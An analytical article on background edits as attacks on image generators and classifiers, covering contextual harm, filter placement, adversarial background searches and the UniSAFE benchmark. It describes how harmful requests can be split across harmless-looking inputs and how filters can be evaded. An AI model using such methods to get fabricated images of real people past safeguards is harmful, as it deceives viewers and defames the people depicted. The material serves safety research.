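# Background edits as attacks on image generators

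## How text changes a background, and when the result is unsafe

A background edit changes the surroundings in a photograph but keeps the main subject. Retouchers used to do this by hand, but an image generator can now do it from one written instruction. The user uploads a picture, names another place, and gets back a picture of the same person there. Most such edits are harmless. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, demonstrates its image tool by putting two men and a dog from uploaded pictures into a snapshot at a children's birthday party.

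A background edit can put a real person into an event that never happened. The uploaded portrait and the instruction may both be ordinary, but the finished picture misleads anyone who takes it for a photograph. Few studies isolate background changes from other edits, and the field has no settled name for them.

### How a diffusion model draws from text

Most published work on text-driven editing uses diffusion models, whose dominance Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey of the field, date from 2022. A diffusion model learns to draw by learning to remove noise. In training, a program compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers (a "latent"), picks a noise level at random and mixes in that much Gaussian noise, which looks like static on a television:

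zₖ = √αₖ · z₀ + √(1 − αₖ) · ε

Here z₀ is the compressed picture, ε is the noise, and αₖ falls towards zero as the step number k rises, so almost nothing of the picture remains at the last step. A neural network takes the noisy array zₖ, the step number and a numerical encoding of the caption, and estimates ε. Training reduces the squared error between this estimate and the true noise.

To make a new picture, the sampler (the program that calls the network) starts from pure noise. In each round, the network estimates the noise, and the sampler subtracts that estimate to get a rough guess at the clean picture. The sampler then adds back slightly less noise than before and passes the result to the network again. After many rounds the noise has become a picture, and a decoder expands it to full size. The network receives the user's text in every round.

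On its own the text often has too weak an effect. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced what is now the common remedy. At each step the network makes two noise estimates, one with the text t and one with a blank (∅) in its place, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ê = e(zₖ, ∅) + s · (e(zₖ, t) − e(zₖ, ∅))

One network can produce estimates with and without text because the training program randomly blanks the caption in some examples. The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the text has no effect, and at s = 1 the sampler uses the ordinary text-conditioned estimate. Above 1, the sampler goes past that estimate and, as *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains, also moves away from what the model would have drawn without text. For example, if the estimate for one entry in the array is 0.2 with a blank caption and 0.3 with text, then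 at a scale of 7.5 the sampler uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95.

Ho and Salimans experimented with class labels rather than sentences, and found that stronger guidance made individual pictures better but the set of pictures less varied. In a background edit, a higher guidance scale should produce backgrounds that fit the instruction more closely but vary less.

But the difference in the brackets covers the whole picture, so the formula doesn't limit the text's influence to the background. Something else has to preserve the subject.

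The noise formulas do not describe autoregressive generators, which produce an image piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before it, much as a language model produces text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers a current generator that takes images as input and transforms them, and OpenAI classes it as autoregressive. Definitions that mention only inputs and outputs still apply to it.

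### Holding the subject in place

A mask keeps the subject more reliably by marking which pixels the editor must keep and which it may redraw. Inpainting redraws the unprotected pixels to fit those that stay. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to give standard test photographs new backgrounds. A segmentation model traces the object, a second model writes a caption for the scene, and an inpainting diffusion model receives the photograph, the mask and a text. The text can be that caption or a description of another setting. The guidance formula is the one above with the photograph and the mask included in both estimates, so the scale amplifies only what the text adds.

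Some pipelines also restore the original subject after the edit. Zang and colleagues describe one from the Emu Edit project that smooths the edge of the mask and then blends the new background with the preserved foreground. Without this step, a mask may not fully protect the subject. *FlashEdit* (2025) reports that many methods visibly change areas outside the editable region even when the mask is precise. It attributes this to attention, the operation by which the network relates every patch of the image to every other patch, because a strong signal from the redrawn region can spread into the protected one.

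Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, did without the mask. They trained a diffusion model on 454,445 synthetic examples, each consisting of a picture, an instruction and the picture after the edit. The "before" captions came from LAION-Aesthetics, an existing collection of captioned images. A language model wrote the instructions and the "after" captions to go with them, and an image generator drew both pictures of each pair. (Among the 700 examples that the team wrote by hand to get the language model started is an instruction to change a background to a city.) The finished editor receives a photograph x and an instruction t, and has a separate scale for each:

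ê = e(zₖ, ∅, ∅) + p · (e(zₖ, x, ∅) − e(zₖ, ∅, ∅)) + s · (e(zₖ, x, t) − e(zₖ, x, ∅))

Raising the scale p keeps the result closer to the photograph, and raising s makes it follow the instruction more closely. The formula lets any pixel change, and it preserves the subject by keeping the whole picture, including the background, close to the photograph, which works against the instruction. Brooks and colleagues fixed s at 7.5, varied p between 1.0 and 2.2, and found that settings that preserved more of the input produced less of the requested edit.

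Newer systems redraw more of the image. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies unified multimodal models, single models that both read and produce text and images, and describes a shift from repainting one region to re-synthesising entire scenes while preserving selected attributes such as a person's identity. These models therefore redraw the person along with the background. The likeness is usually good, but *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an editor that beautified a person and displaced an elephant when neither change was intended. *MIRAGE* (2026) finds that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-Edit, two of the stronger editors it tests, generally follow instructions but frequently alter regions that were not the target. These unintended changes are a problem for someone who wants a damaging picture of a particular person, because a face that changes too much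 is no longer recognisable as that person's.

### Localized and non-localized edits

A localized edit changes one object or region and keeps the rest of the picture, while a non-localized edit changes the setting or the whole scene but keeps the main subject recognisable. The most common non-localized edit is a background change. Zang and colleagues similarly distinguish object-level operations, such as adding or replacing an object, from image-level operations, which include background changes.

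The distinction depends on what changes in the image, whichever tool makes the edit. A mask can mark the sky or the whole background for redrawing, and a mask-free editor can recolour a single car.

A working measure is the share of pixels that change outside the subject's mask:

ρ = (changed pixels outside the mask) ÷ (all pixels outside the mask)

In a photograph of a million pixels where the subject covers 300,000, replacing a cup on a table behind the subject might change 14,000 of the remaining 700,000 pixels, which gives ρ = 2%. Replacing the room with a street might change 680,000 of them, or about 97%. The cut-off is a convention, but most edits should be well above or well below it.

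ρ has to count a pixel as changed only if it changes by more than some threshold, because an editor that redraws the whole scene alters almost every pixel a little. If the subject moves, as He and colleagues' elephant did, the old mask no longer covers it and ρ counts the displaced animal as new background. ρ also doesn't measure whether the subject is still recognisable, which is the other half of the definition and needs a separate check. *HP-Edit* (2026) includes this check in its scoring guide for background replacement, which covers both whether the background changed as instructed and whether the foreground subject came through without distortion.

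A bigger problem is that the number of pixels an edit changes doesn't show how much it changes the picture's meaning. *ScaleEdit-12M* (2026) defines background edits for its graders to include adding or removing contextual elements behind the subject, such as a banner on the wall behind a speaker. The banner may cover 2% of the background, which makes it a localized edit by area, but it can change what the picture appears to record as much as a new room would.

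Lighting, weather and style edits are hard to classify. Zang and colleagues list the first two under "tone" and treat tone and style as separate from background change, although all three are image-level edits. Lighting, weather and style edits can each push ρ close to 100% and alter the subject's own pixels. Turning noon into dusk leaves the person in the same place, so it is a non-localized edit but not a background edit. Small weather changes also keep the same place, but a larger one, such as turning a wet street into a flooded one, makes the picture show a different event. A style change may turn the photograph into a painting with the subject still recognisable, which removes most of the picture's value as false evidence.

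Work on attacks tends to ignore these distinctions. *Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack semantic when it changes an image's content or context in a way people can interpret, rather than adding faint pixel noise. Its examples include changes to an object's shape and colour, weather, background, lighting and overall style. A success rate for semantic attacks in general is therefore weak evidence about background edits.

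### Contextual harm

Write x for the uploaded photograph, t for the instruction, G for the generator and J for a safety judge that returns "pass" or "fail". Contextual harm occurs when

J(x) = pass, J(t) = pass, and J(G(x, t)) = fail.

UniSAFE is a benchmark that sorts unsafe pictures into seven risk categories. Lee and colleagues designed its image-editing part so that the photograph and the text should each look safe alone, and only their combination should lead the generator to make an unsafe picture.

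G starts from random noise, so the same x and t can yield an acceptable picture on one run and an unacceptable one on the next. Strictly, then, contextual harm depends on how often G(x, t) is unacceptable. J stands for one particular policy, and policies differ between providers. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent the same edit requests to several commercial systems and found that OpenAI's GPT Image allowed 70.4% of those involving unsafe political images, while Google's Gemini allowed 34.8%.

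However, Yang and colleagues record whether a system allows or refuses a request and do not grade the returned picture. Contextual harm is defined by the output, and an allowed request may still produce a harmless picture, so a refusal rate cannot show how often contextual harm occurs.

### One portrait and three filters

A user might upload a mayor's official portrait, a head and shoulders in front of a flag, and ask for the mayor to be shown in the defendant's seat in a courtroom. No such trial has taken place. The resulting image contains no violence or nudity, but it could end the mayor's career if it circulated the week before an election.

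A provider can place a filter on the text, on the uploaded image, or on the finished picture.

| Filter | What it receives | What it can detect here | What it has no access to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text filter | The instruction | A request for a courtroom, with no name in it | Who will be sitting there |
| Input-image filter | The portrait | A posed official photograph, perhaps a known face | Where the person will end up |
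| Output filter | The finished picture | A recognisable official on trial | Whether the trial took place |

Only the output filter receives the combination, which is the main argument for having one. But a real press photograph of a real trial could look the same, so the filter cannot tell from the pixels alone that the picture is false. To block it, the filter would have to identify the mayor and apply a rule about real people in damaging scenes, or use a record of how the picture was made.

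Filters also differ in whether they judge their inputs separately or together. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes classifiers that can refuse a request before it reaches the image model, followed by a monitor that checks inputs and outputs. OpenAI says the Images 2.5 monitor checks all the text and images that go into the tool, then the final picture before the user gets it. A monitor with access to both inputs could in principle detect, before the generator draws anything, that a portrait and an instruction together would falsely show someone as a defendant, while separate text and image filters could not.

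Yang and colleagues tested how much weight deployed systems give to the image and to the instruction. They paired each of 660 images, half of them unsafe, with the same nine instructions, making 5,940 requests, so any difference in treatment between safe and unsafe images had to come from the image. Gemini refused 87.1% of requests with openly harmful wording, and GPT Image refused 81.6%. When the image was unsafe but the wording was neutral, such as a request to improve the quality, the refusal rates were 24.2% and 22.4%. With harmful wording, the share of requests allowed differed between safe and unsafe images by only 0.4 percentage points for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT Image.

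These figures come from gemini-2.5-flash-image and gpt-image-1-mini, and the second predates the tools in the two OpenAI documents. In every test case where the model should have refused, at least one input contained something objectionable. In the mayor's case, neither the image nor the wording is objectionable, so a system that relies this heavily on wording would presumably be unlikely to block it.

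### Who is attacking whom

In the mayor's case, the user is the attacker. The user chooses both x and t, wants an output that would fail J, and has to get it past any filters the provider runs. The mayor and anyone the picture deceives are harmed without taking part in the exchange. The mayor could act only beforehand, for instance by adding a protective perturbation to the portrait before publishing it. This is faint noise meant to make generators edit the image badly. UniSAFE also assumes that the attacker is a user who already has an unsafe picture in mind.

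The user can also be the victim. Suppose the mayor's own press office uploads the portrait and asks for a park in the background, but gets a courtroom. Someone has tampered with the copy of the portrait that the office downloaded, or with the model itself. The office believes it is running G(x, t), but it is running either G(x′, t), where x′ is a tampered portrait that looks just like x, or G′(x, t), where G′ is the altered model.

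These situations call for different defences. A filter that looks for bad intent in the instruction is aimed at a malicious user, but the press office's instruction is honest. A way to verify that the photograph and the model are the ones it thinks they are would help the office more. A malicious user succeeds when the output breaks the rules, while someone who tampers with the photograph or the model succeeds when the output departs from the request in the direction they chose, even if it breaks no rule. For example, most content policies would allow a company logo on a wall behind the mayor.

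Some of the most detailed experiments on background edits, by Malik and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, fit neither description. Both groups use a generator to produce pictures that make an image classifier give the wrong label. The target is the classifier, and the attacker runs the generator as a tool, with full access to the generator's internals.

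## Experiments on classifiers: the same object against a new background

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "panda" or "tent", to a picture. Changing the background behind a panda shouldn't change the label, but it often does. Researchers have used image generators to measure how often this happens.

Older attacks on classifiers add faint pixel noise. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SemDiff*, give the usual definition. Write f(x) for the classifier's label, o(x) for the true one, and x′ for the altered picture. Then x′ is a norm-bounded adversarial example if

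‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ and f(x) = o(x) = o(x′) ≠ f(x′).

The first condition caps the size of the change. Under one common cap, δ = 4/255, no colour value may change by more than 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. An unrestricted adversarial example has no cap and needs no original photograph. Any realistic picture with f(x′) ≠ o(x′) counts. For example, Dai and colleagues start from a generated picture of a dog and slightly adjust several attributes, such as the ears and the snout, until the classifier returns "cat".

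Background edits fall under the looser definition because a new room changes most pixels by far more than 4 steps. The experimenter must therefore ensure in some other way that the true label stays the same, usually by keeping the object intact.

### The background as evidence for the label

Malik and colleagues tested how much classifiers rely on the background by blanking out the object and asking for its label. Seven versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, still gave the right label for 20.1% of the photographs on average, and three versions of DINOv2, which learns from a large image collection before training on labels, did so for 39.0%. Random guessing among the 1,000 labels would be right 0.1% of the time.

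The outline of the blanked region could account for some of this. But when the surroundings were a generated field of colour, the figures fell to about 6% and 5%, so most of the information presumably came from the scene. Pandas tend to appear near bamboo, so using the bamboo is sensible on ordinary photographs, but it becomes a weakness when an attacker chooses the background.

### Searching for a background that fools the classifier

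*ObjectCompose*, the pipeline that Malik and colleagues built, masks the object, captions the scene and inpaints new surroundings. For an ordinary edit it stops there. For an adversarial edit it also searches for a background that the classifier gets wrong:

1. The pipeline denoises part of the way and keeps the half-finished latent z, along with c, the numerical encoding of the caption.
2. It finishes the picture and passes it to the classifier.
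3. It computes the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.
4. It changes z and c slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then goes back to step 2.

The search runs for 30 rounds. Its objective is

maximise over z and c: −log P(y | x′), where x′ = G(z, c; x, m).

Here y is the correct label, m is the mask and G is the inpainting generator. The loss is about 0.1 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. The objective doesn't limit how much the background can change, so only the mask preserves the object. Malik and colleagues found that changing z and c together worked better than changing either alone.

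The attacker needs access to the internals of both models. After 30 rounds, c is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, so an attacker could not simply type it into a hosted image tool.

The photographs come from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The team started with 30,000 validation images that an ensemble of classifiers mostly got right. They removed images without a clear border between object and background (a mountain tent, for instance, may have the mountain behind it), which left 15,000, and then removed those without accurate masks. This left 5,505 images in 582 classes, which the team calls ImageNet-B. The adversarial search takes a lot of computation, so the team ran it on only 1,000 of these images, two from each of 500 classes.

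These are the average accuracies of seven ordinary classifiers on that subset. ImageNet-E, an earlier benchmark, uses a diffusion model to make backgrounds more or less complex.

| Background | Accuracy | Points below the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97.71% | |
| ImageNet-E, ordinary | 95.19% | 2.52 |
| ImageNet-E, adversarial | 90.21% | 7.50 |
| Redrawn from the class name | 94.70% | 3.01 |
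| Redrawn from a caption of the original | 91.08% | 6.63 |
| Coloured, worst of four wordings | 83.37% | 14.34 |
| Textured, worst of four wordings | 81.55% | 16.16 |
| Adversarial search | 21.65% | 76.06 |

Malik and colleagues report average accuracy drops of 13.64% for natural backgrounds and 68.71% for adversarial ones. Both are measured from ImageNet-E, not from the original photographs. The first is 95.19 minus 81.55, so it describes the textured backgrounds under their worst wording. For the second, the accuracies in the table give 68.56, not 68.71. Measured from the original photographs, the drops are larger, at 16.16 and 76.06 points.

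The distorted textures are hard to call "natural". Their effect also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, with accuracy on the full 5,505 images ranging from 88.96% to 80.23% across the four texture prompts. More realistic edits reduced accuracy much less. Even the 6.63-point drop with captions doesn't measure the effect of a new setting, because the caption describes the original setting and the drop includes any accuracy lost to redrawing. None of the measured conditions puts the object in a realistic but unrelated setting, which is what an ordinary user usually asks for.

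Redrawing the scene from the class name even raised CLIP's accuracy, by 4.16 points. The team suggests this is because the generator uses CLIP's text encoder. The blanking test fits that explanation. With the object removed, CLIP still correctly labeled 34.6% of these redrawn pictures, compared with 20.1% of the originals. The generator seems to fill the background with things that go with the class.

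Malik and colleagues show that LANCE, an older method that edits a picture by changing its caption, also changes the object. With the backgrounds blanked, accuracy was 84.35% on the original photographs and 71.57% on LANCE's edits. That gap is about as large as LANCE's whole drop in accuracy, so damage to the object could explain all of it. The comparison has no matching figure for their own method, *ObjectCompose*, but they report that it can extend small objects into the background and that a textured background can camouflage the object. They limited both problems by choosing pictures with large objects and widening the masks slightly.

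The adversarial backgrounds were made to fool one classifier, ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell to 2.0%. The other six classifiers weren't used in the search, but they still scored only 14% to 32%. Stronger models did better. The largest DINOv2 model, in a version with extra tokens meant to clean up its attention maps, scored 84.5%. The average of 21.65% therefore describes a particular group of older classifiers, not the effect of adversarial backgrounds on image recognition in general.

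### Steering an instruction through its guidance

Liu and colleagues had already attacked classifiers through instructions in 2023. They took InstructPix2Pix, the mask-free editor by Brooks and colleagues, and left its weights alone. The attack multiplies the editor's two guidance scales, p for the photograph and s for the instruction, by arrays of numbers, α and β:

ê = e(blank) + p · α ⊙ (effect of photograph) + s · β ⊙ (effect of instruction)

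The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so guidance can be strong in one part of the picture and weak in another. Each array has 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 entries. Every entry starts at 1, which gives an ordinary edit, and must stay between 0 and 1. The attacker can therefore only weaken the guidance and cannot add noise directly.

The search maximises

L(f(x′), y) − 100 · max(0, d(x′, x) − 0.3).

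L is the classifier's loss, as before. The distance d is LPIPS, which compares two pictures by their activations in a small neural network and is meant to track perceived similarity better than pixel differences do. There is no penalty up to a distance of 0.3. At 0.35 the penalty is 5, which is more than the attacker would gain by lowering the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.01. Ordinary edits averaged 0.29, so the limit allows a typical edit.

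The team tested 5,000 ImageNet photographs with five instructions each. Four were the same for every picture: night, snow, a sketch and a vintage photograph. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote the fifth from a caption of the picture, for example to add bamboo behind a panda or turn an object silver. Most of these instructions change the whole picture, and the reported averages don't separate out the background edits.

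The much-quoted result concerns Swin-L, then the strongest ImageNet model on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack. Its accuracy under attack fell from 59.56% to 4.98%. The starting figure is already an accuracy under attack, by AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel-noise attacks. On clean photographs the model scored 78.92%. The comparison is easier to follow next to two other versions of the same network:

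| Accuracy of Swin-L | No defence | Trained on adversarial noise | Cleaned by DiffPure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean photographs | 85.06% | 78.92% | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 59.56% | 81.02% |
| Instruction-guided attack | 8.40% | 4.98% | 55.18% |

Without a defense, the model fails completely against pixel noise and less badly against the edits. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked pictures, recovers most of the accuracy against noise but makes the model slightly worse against edits. DiffPure, which adds noise to every incoming picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, helps against both, but these attacks were not designed to get past it. When Liu and colleagues adapted the edits to DiffPure, on 200 images with the snow instruction, the accuracy of the smaller Swin-B fell from 52.0% to 20.5%. Pixel noise adapted in the same way left it at 68.5%.

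An ordinary edit did little harm. In a separate run on 500 images, an undefended Swin-L scored 82.4% both with and without added snow. Searching over β alone lowered its accuracy to 54.2%, α alone to 36.0%, and both together to 8.8%. The model is therefore vulnerable to snow, but finding the edits that fool it takes a search. *ObjectCompose* shows the same pattern, since captioned backgrounds lowered accuracy by a few points and searched backgrounds removed most of it.

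### Attacking the object and keeping its background

*ObjectAdv*, by Zhao, Liang and colleagues (AAAI 2026), is a localized attack that instead alters the object and keeps the background. It works back from the photograph to a noisy latent from which the generator can redraw it. It then denoises normally for most of the steps, so the layout and the object's shape come from the original. It changes the latent to raise the classifier's loss only in the last steps, while switching the text from the true category to a similar one, such as from "lorikeet" to "cockatoo".

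The method finds the object using the generator's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the picture responds to the category's name. It keeps the parts that score above 0.5 and copies the original latent back everywhere else. Further terms in the loss discourage changes to the structure and smooth the seam between object and background.

One experiment compares a localized attack with a whole-image attack that otherwise uses the same method. The quality measure is FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when the sets are more alike.

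| Region open to the attack | Attack success on ResNet-50 | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 99.5% | 39.56 |
| Object, found by attention | 99.2% | 26.79 |
| Random region | 84.6% | 34.50 |

Letting the attack change the background as well as the object raises its success rate by 0.3 percentage points and makes the pictures noticeably less like the originals. An attacker who only wants a wrong label therefore has little reason to change the background. The comparison doesn't include a mask that allows changes only to the background, so it can't show how well background edits alone would work under the same limits.

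To test transfer, Zhao and colleagues made pictures with the localized attack on ResNet-50 and showed them to five other classifiers. The average success rate was 45%, compared with 62% for both DiffAttack and AdvDiff, two earlier methods that also use diffusion models but change the whole picture. Zhao and colleagues argue that such methods transfer well because they distort the picture, and that distorted pictures shouldn't count. After they discard pictures below a quality threshold, the average success rate is 41% for their own method, 33% for DiffAttack and less than 1% for AdvDiff.

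The argument is reasonable for attacks meant to be invisible, but the threshold is a poor test for background edits. It uses PSNR, which measures only pixel differences, and requires a value above 22 dB. This means a typical pixel difference below about 20 on a 255-point scale. Replacing a room with a street would usually exceed that limit however good the street looked, so the filter would reject even a perfect background edit.

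### Attacks that need only a yes or no

All the searches so far use the classifier's internals to find the direction in which the loss rises. Someone attacking a deployed system usually has much less information, perhaps only whether the system accepted the picture. *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, a 2026 workshop paper by Wang and Cullina, studies this case.

The method partly covers the photograph with random noise and lets a diffusion model redraw it. Different noise produces a slightly different picture, so the method tries many noise patterns and submits a quick preview of each to the classifier until one changes the answer. It then looks for nearby noise that keeps the wrong answer but stays closer to the original. Finally, it finishes the picture and checks it again, because the full redrawing sometimes undoes the attack. The classifier returns no gradients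 or confidence scores, and the attack takes about 1,000 queries per picture.

On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the attack succeeded 96.8% of the time against ResNet-50. The edited pictures also worked against three other classifiers 59.5% of the time on average, close to the 61.7% that DiffAttack reached with access to gradients. Decision-only attacks that add pixel noise succeeded 92% to 93% of the time on ResNet-50 but transferred only 7% to 8% of the time, even with 5,000 to 20,000 queries.

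The method has to redraw much of the picture to succeed often. Wang and Cullina measure the amount of noise on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 would cover the photograph completely. The attack succeeded on 5.4% of pictures with a limit of 0.3, and on 93.7% with a limit of 0.6. The edits affect the whole image, changing colour, texture and sometimes content. The method doesn't specify a particular background or use a mask to protect the subject.

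### How the attacks compare

The last column below gives the share of wrong answers from classifiers that the attacker didn't use in making the pictures.

| Attack | What limits the change | What a viewer might notice | Wrong answers elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel noise, decision-only (tested by Wang and Cullina) | Size of the pixel differences | Grain, less of it with more queries | 7–8% |
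| Object only (Zhao and colleagues) | Mask and structure terms | Changed detail on the object | 45% |
| Whole image, by instruction (Liu and colleagues) | Perceptual distance | Night, snow or a new style | 43% |
| Whole image, decision-only (Wang and Cullina) | Amount of noise before redrawing | Shifted colours, textures or content | 60% |
| Background only (Malik and colleagues) | Mask | New surroundings | 75% |

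These percentages can't be ranked because the teams used different photographs, classifiers and counting methods. Malik and colleagues kept only photographs that classifiers already got right, so nearly all of their 75% is due to the attack. Liu and colleagues used a random sample, and their undefended classifiers were wrong on about 20% of it before any edit.

The same problem affects a transfer figure that Liu and colleagues report. Pictures made to fool Swin-L left a ResNet-18 with 17.42% accuracy, which they describe as a success rate of 82.58%. If they mean the adversarially trained ResNet-18, as the context suggests, more than half of those errors would have happened without the attack, because that model gets only 52.92% right on clean photographs.

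Anyone can see that a background has changed by comparing the image with the original, but without the original, a viewer can't tell that a plausible street has replaced a room. Pixel noise doesn't change the scene, but when it is strong enough to notice, it looks like a fault in the picture.

The visibility figures in these comparisons come from image metrics, which rank the attacks differently. In Wang and Cullina's tests, images from HopSkipJump, a pixel-noise attack, had an LPIPS distance of 0.043 from the originals, compared with 0.144 for their edits. But the noisy images had a worse FID, at 115.0 compared with 68.2 for the edits. They were closer to their own originals but less like natural photographs as a group. Neither metric measures whether a person would become suspicious.

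The results for defences are more consistent. Defences built for pixel noise rely on the noise being small or unnatural, and the changes in an edited scene are neither. DiffPure, for example, moves an image towards something a diffusion model might generate, but the attack images already came from a diffusion model. Against DiffPure, the attack by Zhao and colleagues still succeeded 60.5% of the time and the one by Wang and Cullina 67.5%, compared with 17.7% for HopSkipJump. The attacker had not adapted to the defence in either test.

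Adversarial training can make background sensitivity worse. In the tests by Malik and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 10.3 points on coloured backgrounds, falling from 98.5% to 88.2%. A ResNet-50 trained against moderate pixel noise lost 30 points, falling from 83.2% to 53.2%, although nobody had attacked it. Two models trained on stylised pictures, which should push a model to attend to the object, also lost 27 points on coloured backgrounds. Larger models and broader training data helped more than any of these special methods.

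### From a wrong label to a missed harm

Safety filters are often classifiers, so a background might mislead them too. Wang and Cullina name content filters among the systems that give only a yes or no, although their experiments use ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The decision-only setting resembles that of a user whose picture a service accepts or refuses. However, a provider could easily spot or block 1,000 attempts at a single picture.

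An attack on a filter also has to produce one particular answer, "pass", out of what may be only two. In most of these experiments, any wrong label counts as a success, even mistaking one dog breed for another, and a classifier with 1,000 labels has 999 ways to be wrong. The object experiments give no estimate of how often a new background would get an image past a filter.

The picture also has to stay harmful. To show the mayor on trial, the attacker needs a convincing courtroom, but a search like the one in *ObjectCompose* changes the background to whatever makes the classifier fail, which may no longer be a courtroom. An attack guided by an instruction keeps more control over the scene, so the method of Liu and colleagues is probably the closer model for this case. They also attacked three classifiers that label scenes rather than objects, which is closer to what a filter for settings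 would have to do. Without a defence, their accuracy fell from 53–55% to under 1%.

Newer filters may use models that read a picture and describe it, and there is less evidence about those. Malik and colleagues tested an image captioner, BLIP-2, by comparing its captions before and after each background change. Similarity was 0.66 for coloured backgrounds and 0.62 for adversarial ones, so the adversarial search had little extra effect. But a good caption should change when the background does, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean an error.

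An object's true label stays the same when the background changes, so the obvious remedy for a classifier misled by such changes is to train it to ignore the background. But when a filter is meant to catch contextual harm, the correct answer depends partly on the background. A filter trained to ignore backgrounds would do better on the tests in *ObjectCompose* but would let the mayor's courtroom picture through.

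## Tests of generators: harmless photograph, harmless instruction, harmful picture

To measure contextual harm, an experimenter has to give a generator a picture and an instruction that each look acceptable, then judge the output. Lee and colleagues did this thousands of times for UniSAFE, published in March 2026. They tested two commercial systems and 13 open models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's filters.

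### One unsafe picture, four ways to ask for it

Lee and colleagues start from the unsafe result and work back to the request. They divide unsafe pictures into 15 types and choose 20 "unsafe triggers" for each. A trigger is the smallest element that makes a request break the rules, so removing it makes the request acceptable. "Knife attack" is a trigger, but "kitchen knife attack" isn't, because "kitchen" adds nothing to the violation. Another example is a political figure in a fabricated situation, which would cover the mayor in the courtroom.

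Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, then writes a target description that puts the trigger into an otherwise ordinary scene and states what the finished picture should show. Three candidates for each trigger would make 900 (15 × 20 × 3). After a program removed near-duplicates and human reviewers removed weak cases, 781 remained. An appendix gives the number as 862, but only 781 fits the published total of 6,802 cases, since each image target appears in four tasks and each of the 1,226 text targets appears in three (781 × 4 + 1,226 × 3 = 6,802).

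These are the four image tasks. The last column applies them to the mayor, who is not in UniSAFE.

| Task | What the generator receives | The mayor's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-to-image | The target description | A sentence describing the mayor on trial |
| Single edit | One picture and an instruction | The portrait and a request for a courtroom |
| Composition | Two pictures and an instruction | The portrait, an empty courtroom and a request to combine them |
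| Four-turn editing | A text, then three further instructions | A harmless first picture that turns into the trial by degrees |

All four tasks share a target, so Lee and colleagues can compare them without comparing different harms. But in the text-to-image task, the generator receives the target description word for word, so the harm is explicit, while the other three tasks spread it over several inputs that should each look harmless. Any difference in results between text-to-image and the other tasks could therefore come from disguising the harm as much as from adding pictures.

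The input pictures were generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, not photographed, and the team dropped any case for which the model refused. Gemini is also one of the two commercial systems tested, so its own filters had already let every input picture through once. That may make it look somewhat worse compared with GPT-5, the OpenAI system. The guidelines for choosing triggers also preferred general triggers to those with specific names, so a filter that recognises real faces would have had little to detect.

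### How the pictures get their grades

Three models judge every output: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Each gives a yes-or-no verdict and a risk rating. A refusal counts as 0, a harmless picture as 1, a moderately harmful one as 2 and a highly harmful one as 3. The attack success rate is the share of harmful verdicts, averaged over the judges. Write s for the share of requests that end in a harmless picture, m for moderate harm and g for high harm. Then

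attack success rate = m + g, and average risk rating = s + 2m + 3g.

The risk rating can mislead, because a model that draws something harmless scores worse than one that refuses. On one text task, the open model Show-o never refused but produced nothing harmful, so it had an average risk rating of 1.00 despite a success rate of 0.0%.

Lee and colleagues average the scores within each type of harm, then within each of seven broad categories, then across the categories. Fabricated events, the type closest to the mayor's picture, are one of two types in the forgery category, so that type counts for one fourteenth of the final score.

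To check the judges, three people rated up to 3,540 outputs, of which 1,650 were pictures. Their ratings correlated with the judges' at r = 0.962, based on only 20 pairs of averages, each for one system on one task. This suggests that the judges rank systems and tasks much as people do, but they may still misgrade individual pictures, because such errors can cancel out in an average.

A correlation also ignores differences in strictness, and the judges differ a lot in that. These are their separate success rates for composition:

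| Generator | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5 nano as judge | Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 34.7% | 42.6% | 27.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 38.7% | 54.4% | 37.4% | 43.5% |
| OmniGen2 (open) | 16.2% | 45.0% | 17.2% | 26.1% |

Two of the three judges rate about one in six of OmniGen2's pictures as harmful, and the third rates almost one in two as harmful. None of these rates is close to the model's published average. Comparisons between tasks are more reliable than absolute rates, and most reliable where all three judges agree on which task produces more harmful pictures.

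### Filters make the disguise worthwhile

| Attack success rate | Text-to-image | Single edit | Composition | Four-turn editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| OmniGen2 (open) | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |
| BAGEL (open) | 66.8% | 55.0% | not supported | 60.2% |

Lee and colleagues report elevated violations in composition and multi-turn editing. For composition, this holds only for GPT-5, where all three judges find more harm than with plain text. Gemini's rate is about the same as its text-to-image rate, though one judge finds 6.7 points less harm, another 5.5 points more, and the third almost no difference. The three open models that accept a pair of pictures all produce less harm from them than from text. OmniGen2's rate falls by more than half, Nexus-GEN's falls from 42.6% to 28.2%, and UniWorld-V1's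 falls from 59.6% to 28.5%.

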